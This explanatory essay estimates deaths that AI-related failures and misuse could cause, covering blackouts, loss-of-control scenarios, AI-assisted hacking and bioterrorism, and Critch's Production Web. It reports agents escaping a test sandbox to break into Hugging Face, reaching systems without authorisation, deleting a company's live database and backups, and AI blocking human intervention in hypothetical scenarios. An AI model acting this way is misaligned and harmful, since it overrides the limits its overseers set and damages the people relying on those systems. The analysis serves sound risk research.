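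Researchers suspect that climbing stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies all contributed. The blackout also stopped the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Someone with heart disease on the twentieth floor might have had to carry water up the stairs.

The evidence from the ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal is less certain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that there were 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95 per cent interval from 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed only seven. The researchers trained a statistical model on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and checked its predictions against early 2025. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian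 Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths, but its interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Spain over the whole week. This may be because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because the extra days added statistical noise. They found no clear increase in Portugal over either period.

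Weather can make a blackout much deadlier. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas shut down power plants and gas supplies just as people needed more heat. Grid operators cut power to millions of homes to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and some homes stayed without power for several days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths (range 426 to 978) based on excess deaths. Both figures include people whom the storm would have killed even if the power had stayed on.

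Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the island's government initially counted 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University (2018) later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, after allowing for people who had left the island. Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and estimated 4,645 deaths by the end of 2017, with a confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. They attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. The households they surveyed went an average of 84 days without electricity.

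| Place | Time without power | Extra deaths | Extra deaths per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | Up to 2 days | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 246 to 700 | 8 to 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average | 2,975 | 900 |

Puerto Rico lost about 80 times as many people per million as New York. The hurricane also wrecked homes and roads, so the power cuts can't explain the whole difference. A study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma better isolates the effect of losing power, because it compares residents who had all been through the same storm. Residents whose homes lost power had a death rate about 25 per cent higher over the next week, and about 10 per cent higher over 30 days, than those whose homes kept it.

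### Why a long outage is worse than a large one

Many people survive a short outage because of reserves, such as batteries, generator fuel or a week's supply of medicine. Suppose these reserves protect everyone for three days, after which the outage kills one person in 100,000 each day. In a region of 10 million people, a four-day outage would kill 100. Doubling the number of people affected would raise the deaths to 200, but doubling the length of the outage would raise them to 500, because people would spend five days without reserves instead of one.

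Real reserves run out at different times, and New York's figures show that some people die almost immediately. The size of a blackout also affects how long it lasts, because a single city can borrow generators and repair crews from its neighbours, but in a national blackout the neighbours need them too.

Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses, told Congress that a year-long national blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans. These pulses are bursts of energy that could destroy electrical equipment after a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Earlier, in 2008, a congressman had asked William Graham, who chaired the commission, about a novel in which 90 per cent of Americans die after an electromagnetic pulse attack. Graham replied that a rural economy could probably support about 10 per cent of the population.

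The 90 per cent figure was a rough judgement about how many people could live without modern infrastructure, and the historical evidence doesn't support it. Parts of Puerto Rico had no power for almost a year, yet about 0.09 per cent of the population died because of the hurricane and its aftermath. The death rate would have to be 1,000 times higher to reach 90 per cent. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, and many residents left. The whole United States couldn't rely on help on that scale.

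The country might not run out of food. An American corn harvest is about 15 billion bushels, most of which normally becomes animal feed or fuel. A bushel contains about 93,000 calories, so 340 million people eating 2,100 calories a day would need about 2.8 billion bushels a year. One harvest could feed them for roughly five years, but trucks would need diesel to deliver it, and filling stations need electricity to pump the diesel. People without clean water would become ill long before they starved. Millions of deaths seem possible if fuel and water supplies failed everywhere for months. But a government that restored even a small part of the grid could power water pumps and refineries first.

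A software failure would also have to keep the power off for a year. Spain's grid operators had restored about 99 per cent of supply by the morning after the blackout, because the equipment was mostly intact. To cause a much longer blackout, an AI system would probably have to destroy a lot of hardware, such as large transformers, which can take years to replace, or keep engineers from restarting the grid.

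### The $2.26 trillion blackout

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical estimates of the harm that would result if AI systems escaped human control in various ways. One of its scenarios is a blackout, taken from a story by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) in which AI systems manage energy use. The systems cause blackouts, which lead people to buy batteries, and charging the batteries increases demand. By 2028, some of the systems are blocking human intervention.

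The story doesn't say how much electricity is missing. Stix and colleagues assume that 5 to 15 per cent of demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. They multiply the missing electricity by an estimate of what each megawatt-hour is worth to customers:

82 million MWh × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

246 million MWh × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The average is about $2.26 trillion. (The appendix gives the lower figure as $0.82 billion, which is a misprint.) The values per megawatt-hour come from a study of Texas and apply to outages of 8 to 16 hours. Nobody knows whether they hold for Europe or for a three-month shortage.

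The estimate doesn't include deaths, and we can't calculate them from the monetary figure. If grid operators spread a 5 to 15 per cent shortage equally among customers, everyone would lose power for between 1 hour 12 minutes and 3 hours 36 minutes a day. People would find that miserable, but they could charge batteries and pump water between cuts. South Africans lived with longer cuts than this for much of 2023.

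The operators could also leave some people with no power at all. Then 5 to 15 per cent of about 790 million people, or roughly 40 million to 119 million, would go without electricity for three months, which is close to the average in Puerto Rico. At Puerto Rico's death rate, about 36,000 to 107,000 of them would die. The method that Stix and colleagues use gives the same cost in both cases.

In the most expensive infrastructure scenario from Stix and colleagues, an AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks. They estimate the cost at up to $25.4 trillion by scaling up the cost of Hurricane Maria as if it had hit the entire United States. Scaling up the hurricane's deaths in the same way gives about 300,000. This could be too high, because a lockout wouldn't destroy homes as a hurricane does, or too low, because no unaffected part of the country could send help.

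### How much does AI control today?

These scenarios require AI to have much more control over essential services than it seems to have now. Three days before the ground stop, the FAA expanded an AI tool called SMART to all 22 regional centres. It predicts delays and suggests new routes, but specialists review its suggestions and local controllers make the final decision (Chen, 2026, *FAA’s AI Rollout Followed by Nationwide Ground Stop*). Officials ruled out SMART as the cause of the ground stop within hours (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). That was quick, given that the transport secretary said four days later that the root cause was still unclear, but the later findings about the router support their conclusion.

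In a survey of US hospitals that Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* (2025), about 65 per cent used predictive models, and most of these got them from the company that supplied their patient records system. Because hospitals share suppliers, one fault could affect many of them at once, which is called a common-mode failure. But most of these models only advise staff, who can ignore them. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that one widely used model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital, but doctors and nurses could still recognise sepsis themselves.

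There seems to be no reliable public count of the power grids, hospitals or waterworks where AI can act without a person's approval. Grids have used automatic controls for decades, but most of these are much simpler than a chatbot or an agent. The use of AI without human approval could grow quickly if agents prove cheaper than staff. Even a tool meant only to advise can effectively make the decisions if busy people approve whatever it suggests.

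### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents don't always stay within the systems people give them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They were supposed to be in a sealed test environment, but they got onto the internet and compromised some of the systems that ran Hugging Face's service, according to andmagazine's *Part 2*. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect it until 19 July.

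Other agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Anthropic's models also got into outside organisations' systems during evaluations. There are no reports that anyone was hurt in these incidents. Several of them, including the Hugging Face attack, happened during testing before release, so a slower release wouldn't have prevented them. Longer testing might even have given the agents more opportunities to escape, unless the company had made the test environment more secure.

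In April 2026, an AI agent already on the market deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent had tried to fix a problem with a password or similar credential by deleting something. The deletion took nine seconds, and the company's systems were down for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. The backups were also deleted. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent had found an access key that let it delete data without confirmation, and that PocketOS could restore only part of what it lost. Most of this account comes from the company's founder, and user error may have contributed.

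People who rent cars can wait a day or two. If the same thing happened to the ambulance dispatch system of a city that gets 1,000 emergency calls a day, 1,250 calls would come in over 30 hours. If one caller in 100 needed an ambulance urgently enough for a delay to matter, and the delay killed one in ten of those, one or two people would die. These numbers are invented, but even if the death toll were ten times higher, one city's failure would kill about a dozen people.

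About 40 such cities would have to lose their dispatch systems at the same time for 50 people to die, and about 800 for 1,000 to die. This could happen only if the cities shared a supplier, the agent could damage all of their records at once, the backups failed, and dispatchers could not work with a map, a radio and paper. In the incidents of 2026, agents got into systems without permission and, at PocketOS, destroyed data and backups together. None of these agents is known to have disabled a service that people needed to stay alive.

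People can still attack vital services without AI. According to Machine's *System shocks* (2026), saboteurs physically attacked power infrastructure in Germany just before news broke in September 2026 that AI agents had been using a German wiki to communicate. Researchers had found 18,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

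## Would fast release help attackers cause mass casualties?

Some people want to kill many others but lack the skill. An AI product could give them that skill even if it had no faults for testers to find. The same product also helps the people who prevent attacks, and a lot depends on which side can use it first.

Attackers can often move faster than defenders. An attacker can download a model in an hour and try it on a hundred targets, and only one attempt has to work. A hospital has to learn that its software has a flaw, wait for a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything and install it on every computer. Defences against disease are slower still. Companies that make DNA have to screen orders, and doctors have to notice an outbreak before anyone can start developing a vaccine.

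### AI as a hacker

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models do self-contained exercises in finding weaknesses, and AISI compares their success with the time a human expert would need. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks and AISI had only six that lasted eight hours or more.

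The second kind of test is a simulated attack on a small network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an imitation company, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete an attack on an imitation industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The industrial control result matters more for loss of life because such systems run power stations and waterworks.

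These were easy targets, though, because AISI gave the models network access at the start and nobody was defending the network. AISI says it can't tell how the results would carry over to well-defended systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows that AI agents can get into at least some real systems. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), the agents took hours to do what would probably have taken a person weeks.

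### A record number of software flaws

The US National Vulnerability Database recorded nearly 17,500 new software flaws in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Patchpocalypse* (2026). Microsoft's update that month covered 1,415 flaws, compared with a previous average of about 100 a month. AI models found many of them.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. Google's researchers saw attacks on about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But the researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds.

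In July, Business Standard reported that the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no increase. By October, additions to that list were up 37 per cent on a year earlier, while published flaws were up 105 per cent, according to figures from Cisco's security research arm, Cisco Talos, cited in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). The share of flaws that attackers use therefore fell by about a third, which is reassuring about AI-found bugs in general. But it doesn't help hospitals much, because the harm they suffer depends on the number of attacks.

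Attackers are also getting faster. The security firm VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Another firm, Recorded Future, told Business Standard that the average had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The two firms must be measuring different things, and both sell security services, but both report that the time is getting shorter.

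When a flaw is published so that people can fix it, attackers learn about it too. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software that companies use to give staff remote access to computers. Within four days of its publication, one group of attackers was using it, and five more groups had started within the week. Google's researchers suspect that most of the growth in attacks comes from flaws that were already public.

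In late October, researchers disclosed weaknesses in PHP, the programming language behind a large part of the web. Some governments took their websites offline because they didn't think they could install the patch before hackers attacked, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. A day into the response, one security firm believed that criminals had not yet built a working tool to exploit the weaknesses.

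### Deaths from ransomware

The best evidence that a cyberattack can kill comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's files and demand payment. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) linked attacks on US hospitals to the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, compared with about 4 in 100 of those who were already in hospital when an attack began. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

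That is roughly 7 to 11 deaths a year. If AI made such attacks ten times as common and each was just as deadly, they would cause about 70 to 110 deaths a year. The real toll is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone who died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital.

Deaths could rise faster than the number of attacks if attacks disabled many hospitals in one area at the same time. After ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego in 2021, two nearby emergency departments received 35 per cent more patients by ambulance, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled (Dameff and colleagues, 2023). If the nearby hospitals had been disabled too, those ambulances would have had to take patients farther away.

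If ransomware struck all 759 hospitals where researchers saw signs of disruption during the CrowdStrike outage, and each had 50 elderly patients, one extra death per 100 of those patients would mean about 380 deaths. An attacker would need about 2,600 such incidents to kill a million people.

A worm, which copies itself from computer to computer, is the most likely way to hit so many hospitals at once. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how much the danger would grow if AI let more people write attack code that only elite hackers can write now, but it estimates economic damage, not deaths. The WannaCry worm of 2017 disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts in England, and Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no significant rise in mortality. The disruption lasted about a week, and a longer one would presumably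 have been much worse, as with blackouts.

### How long defenders have

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected partners, who used it to find flaws in important software. They have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. Restricting a model gives defenders a head start until attackers can get a similar one, which will often be an open-weight model.

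Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the Belfer Center's paper on AI-assisted terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that open-weight models stay about six months behind the best closed ones. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Casper thought an open-weight model might match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas.

A simple model shows why a few months matter so much. Suppose defenders need d months to find a flaw and write a patch, and that half of the remaining owners install it in every h months after that. If attackers get an equally capable model after L months, the share of computers still exposed is

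(1/2)^((L − d)/h)

With d and h both at 2 months, the result depends on the lag as follows:

| Lag of open-weight models | Computers still exposed |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 3% |
| 6 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 71% |

Halving the lag from six months to three nearly triples the number of exposed computers. However, if defenders also worked twice as fast, with d and h at 1 month, only 25 per cent would still be exposed after three months. Exposure therefore depends on how fast defenders work as well as on the lag. If a company published the weights of its most capable model on the first day, L would be zero and nobody would have a patch.

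In practice there are complications, and most of them favour attackers. Attackers can sometimes work out a flaw from its patch, even if their model couldn't have found the flaw alone. And in October, six months after Mythos Preview was announced, defenders reported more new flaws than ever, so six months clearly wasn't long enough to find them all.

Some owners will never get a patch, so each newly found flaw in their equipment only puts them at more risk. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigerators, for which the manufacturer had stopped issuing patches in March. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database. Equipment from the same product line was among the machines compromised when saboteurs attacked the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets. France blames a unit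 of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the sabotage. Clubic, which reports all this, doesn't connect the sabotage with AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

A biological attack could kill far more people than ransomware, because a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker. There is less evidence on whether AI helps with biological attacks, because nobody can ethically test this with a dangerous organism.

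The largest experiment used a harmless virus instead. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual filters for dangerous content switched off.

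Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. AI was less useful for a task that required analysing genetic sequences, because the models often got the details wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

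The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for those models.

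The newest of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial and are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the participants also had an easier task than a terrorist would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials and never had to combine the steps into one project.

Five novices succeeded without AI, which is a little worrying. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work for a bomb. The comparison is limited because he was making an explosive, not a living organism, but his case is still a good reason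 not to rely on inexperience as a safeguard.

### What developers think

The companies have been more cautious than the trial result might suggest. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with protections designed for models that might help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

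These judgements don't necessarily conflict with the trial. A company may add protections because it cannot rule out dangerous help, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what a typical novice achieved.

Anthropic went further in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, telling investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to the Harvard Gazette. In a prospectus, companies list whatever might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so I wouldn't read this as a forecast.

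GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to turn capability into expected deaths. Suppose AI raised the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which GovAI equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The implied toll is

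12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

In nearly every year nobody would die, but in a rare year more than a million people might, so mortality data would not reveal the risk beforehand.

The estimate depends on an assumed gain of 10 points. A rough calculation from the counts in Hong and colleagues' trial gives a best estimate slightly below zero, and the largest gain that fits the data is about 7 points. But most participants were undergraduates, their task only simulated the real one, and newer AI could well produce a larger gain.

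### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

The Belfer Center's October 2026 paper describes a hypothetical AI-assisted terrorist attack that crosses the legal threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the AI would probably be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can guard against misuse by keeping dangerous research out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching conversations for signs of a plot and quietly banning suspicious users. Casper thinks a company that does all of this can make its model very secure, though not perfectly secure. An open-weight model lacks most of these protections. Someone can train away its refusals for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and Casper says about 15,000 such uncensored models are already on Hugging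 Face.

One recent test suggests that the big companies haven't reached Casper's standard. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The investigators judged the plans viable, but nobody tried to carry them out.

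Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and is much more confident about hacking than about biological or chemical weapons. He expects an attack eventually because he thinks any dangerous AI capability that can exist ends up spreading widely. That would probably give terrorists access to such tools, but it doesn't show how many people they would kill. Nor does meeting the Belfer Center's threshold, because financial damage alone can be enough. GovAI estimates that the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage, and it caused no known deaths. If terrorists had released it, the damage would have been ten times the Belfer Center's financial limit.

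### What terrorists have done so far

Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* says that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials in the Bush administration were preoccupied with the idea of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but that terrorists went on to produce only crude weapons that killed few people. It argues that AI and synthetic biology may change this, since many terrorists are well educated.

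*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) finds little evidence that AI has made terrorists much more capable. It notes that terrorists usually prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, so those who can get a gun or a truck have little reason to spend months developing a weapon in a laboratory.

AI can also make ordinary weapons deadlier. A researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, in 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its bombs, study its failed attacks and learn to arm drones. Their accounts are hard to check, and none of the cases yet amounts to an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. But if the accounts are accurate, AI may already have contributed to deaths in the war, and nobody is likely to count those deaths separately.

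### RAND on extinction

The usual objection to these fears is that knowledge alone doesn't kill anyone. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, money and a way to reach the victims, all without being caught. If k is the chance of getting the knowledge right and m is the chance of managing everything else, the attack succeeds with probability

k × m

Suppose k is 1 in 10 and m is 1 in 100, so the plan works once in 1,000 attempts. Perfect advice raises k to 1, but the plan still fails 99 times out of 100, which supports the objection. However, the attack is also ten times as likely to succeed as before, which would matter a great deal if the weapon could start a pandemic.

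The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied similar reasoning to human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it for a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

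- Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. People live all over the world, and RAND concluded that even a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, was unlikely to kill everyone.
- A pathogen is the more serious threat, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* also reports. Yet one that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and many of them would be in remote places. An AI system that wanted to finish the job would have to find them.
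- To make the planet uninhabitable, an AI system would have to produce enormous quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. It would need factories, and would have to keep people from shutting them down.

In each case, the AI system would have to intend to kill everyone, control important physical systems, persuade or trick people into helping, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. RAND considers this extremely difficult but not impossible.

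RAND's argument about extinction is much less comforting when applied to large-scale loss of life. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, which would still fall short of extinction. An epidemic that killed one person in 10,000 worldwide would cause 800,000 deaths, and the attacker would not have to hunt for survivors or build any factories.

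Physical steps are less of a barrier to a cyberattack than to a biological attack, because a cyberattack is software and an AI agent can carry out most of it. AI therefore removes the most obstacles from a kind of attack that has killed relatively few people. Biological weapons could kill far more, but the physical barriers to them are highest.

### When release helps defenders

People who favour wide release argue that defenders need the best tools too. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told Reuters he expects that finding so many hidden flaws will mean a couple of frightening years, after which the internet will be safer than before.

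For software, it seems plausible that fast release will favor defenders in the long run. Fixed flaws stay fixed, and old code contains only so many of them, which is why Cisco Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off. But defenders benefit only if they can find the flaws first and install patches before attackers strike. A large bank with thousands of engineers may manage this, but volunteers who maintain free software often can't, even with AI to help them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team.

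Giving a model to defenders first helps protect against attacks, as long as those defenders include the people responsible for critical software. A small town's water company probably won't be included. A wider release might be better for such places if a supplier could use the model to patch their systems.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against in this way. If someone uses an AI model to work out how a new virus could infect people, nobody can quickly make eight billion people immune to it. Scientists designed one of the first covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise a vaccine in Britain or the United States until December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 4.5 million excess deaths that year. Better AI might have sped up the design a little, but most of the delay was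 in testing, manufacturing and distribution.

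## Could an automated economy slowly stop supporting human life?

Some AI safety researchers think AI could eventually kill people without an attacker or a faulty product. Companies would hand work over to AI one job at a time because it was cheaper, until the economy could run without people. The economy might then gradually stop producing what people need to live.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes this scenario in a story called the Production Web. A multipolar failure is a disaster involving many AI systems and organisations, none of which is mainly to blame.

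### The Production Web

In the story, technology companies start selling "management assistants", programs that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and even settle quarrels, so they let it. It spreads through almost every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose business to those that don't.

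The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply raw materials, land or electricity, others construct buildings, and a new kind of manufacturer uses robots to make almost anything. Together they can operate without buying anything from outside the group. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers.

At first, goods are very cheap and the dismissed workers get generous retirement packages. In Critch and Russell's retelling, the average quality of life also rises in almost every country. The men laid off in Pennsylvania, by contrast, lost much of their income and died sooner.

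Oversight fails next. The companies start paying one another in digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without records to follow. Courts can't do much either, because competition law mostly depends on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are better off than ever. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them.

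By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer gain from pleasing people, so they do less and less for them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle because the machines don't need them, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules. Some people ask for a shutdown, but that would require governments to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

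These versions end the same way because competition pushes every company in the same direction. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and the stray catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Making one company's AI safe would therefore achieve little, because a rival would take that company's place.

The slower versions of this scenario deserve more attention than the fastest, which takes only a year or two and relies on numbers that are hard to believe. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations win people over with free houses, then build factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more every day. At that rate, one factory would become 6¹⁴, or about 78 billion, in two weeks, more than nine for every person alive. No mine could supply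 metal that quickly. Critch allows months for this expansion and takes no position on how fast it could happen.

### The danger of a shutdown

Switching the companies off could also kill people. In Critch and Russell's scenario, the best outcome is an orderly shutdown followed by decades of economic disruption, deprivation and "possibly famine". The alternatives are a war against the companies or extinction. Clinics that have let their nurses go and depend on the faulty health app have the same problem, but here it affects the whole economy. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else.

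They don't estimate how many people would starve. For a sense of scale, China's grain output fell by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960, after the government had forced farmers into communes. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 15 million to 45 million. The government made the famine much worse by taking grain from starving villages, which a government trying to save people from the Production Web would presumably not do. Famine is a real danger in such a shutdown, but a careful government might avoid it by stockpiling food beforehand or by leaving the automated farms running while it shut down everything else.

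### Christiano's objection

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments under Critch's post that Critch hadn't explained how the companies' owners lose out in his story. He argued that if every company had an AI that did what its shareholders wanted, the companies would still automate everything and trade with each other, because that makes the most money. But they would pay the money to their shareholders, who would spend some of it on food. If farmland and water were running out, the AIs would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity for the factories. If they saw a disaster coming, they would tell their boards.

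On this view, competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why people stop getting any of what they produce. Christiano thinks people could be cut off only if the AI systems didn't do what their owners wanted, which is the ordinary problem of AI alignment.

Critch replied that an AI could serve its owners well at first and then gradually less well, with their consent. In his scenario, an AI chief executive regularly meets the board to check that the board would want its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board members tell it to act without consulting them. It may warn that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree on a slower pace, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

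A rough calculation shows why the meetings matter. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of the match between what the company does and what its owners want, and the errors build up. After 100 decisions the match is

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

and after 10,000 decisions it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

If a company's board reviews an AI's work after every 100 decisions, it has only small errors to correct, but if it waits for 10,000, the accumulated errors will have changed the company almost beyond recognition. Critch used similar arithmetic to argue that nearly perfect alignment isn't good enough. However, the calculation assumes that every error makes things worse and that the AI never corrects its own errors.

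Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want is exactly what he means by a misaligned AI. So he and Critch disagree partly about what "misaligned" means, but also about what researchers should do. Christiano would put more effort into making each AI do what its owner wants, and Critch would put more into helping companies and countries reach agreements.

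### Can nearly obedient AI systems ruin the world together?

Another commenter imagined two AI systems whose goals were nine-tenths human values and one-tenth control of resources. The idea is easier to see with 1,000 companies. Suppose that each company's AI cares nine times as much about human welfare as about its own resources. By expanding, a company gains 1 unit of resources and lowers human welfare by 0.1 units. Its AI scores this as

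0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01

The score is positive, so the company expands. But when all 1,000 companies expand, human welfare falls by 100 units, and each AI's score is

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.9

Each AI makes the best choice it can on its own, yet all of them end up with results that are terrible by their own goals. This supports Critch's argument, because AI systems whose goals mostly match people's can still do great harm together.

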